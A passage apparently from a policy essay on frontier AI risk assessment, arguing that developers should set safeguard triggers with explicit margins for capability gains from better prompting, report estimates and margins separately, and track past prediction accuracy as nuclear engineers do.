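A developer could fill this gap without a scale like the rope's. Suppose its threshold is a score of 60 percent on some test, and better prompting and tools have raised past models' scores by up to 15 points within a year of release. The developer could then add safeguards at 45 percent. Others could challenge the 15-point figure, and the developer could revise it as it collected more cases.

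It is also better for a developer to report its best estimate and its margin separately than to hide the margin in the estimate, because others can then accept one and dispute the other. When Wisakanto and colleagues' spreadsheet keeps the highest of several estimates, a reader can't tell how much of the final risk level reflects danger and how much reflects caution. The Red Book's committee wanted to avoid this problem by separating the assessment of risk from the decision about it.

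Under the code, the margin should also reflect how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. To comply seriously, a company would have to keep its old predictions and compare them with what its models later did. After a few years, it would have the beginnings of a record like the failure data nuclear engineers have for pumps and valves.
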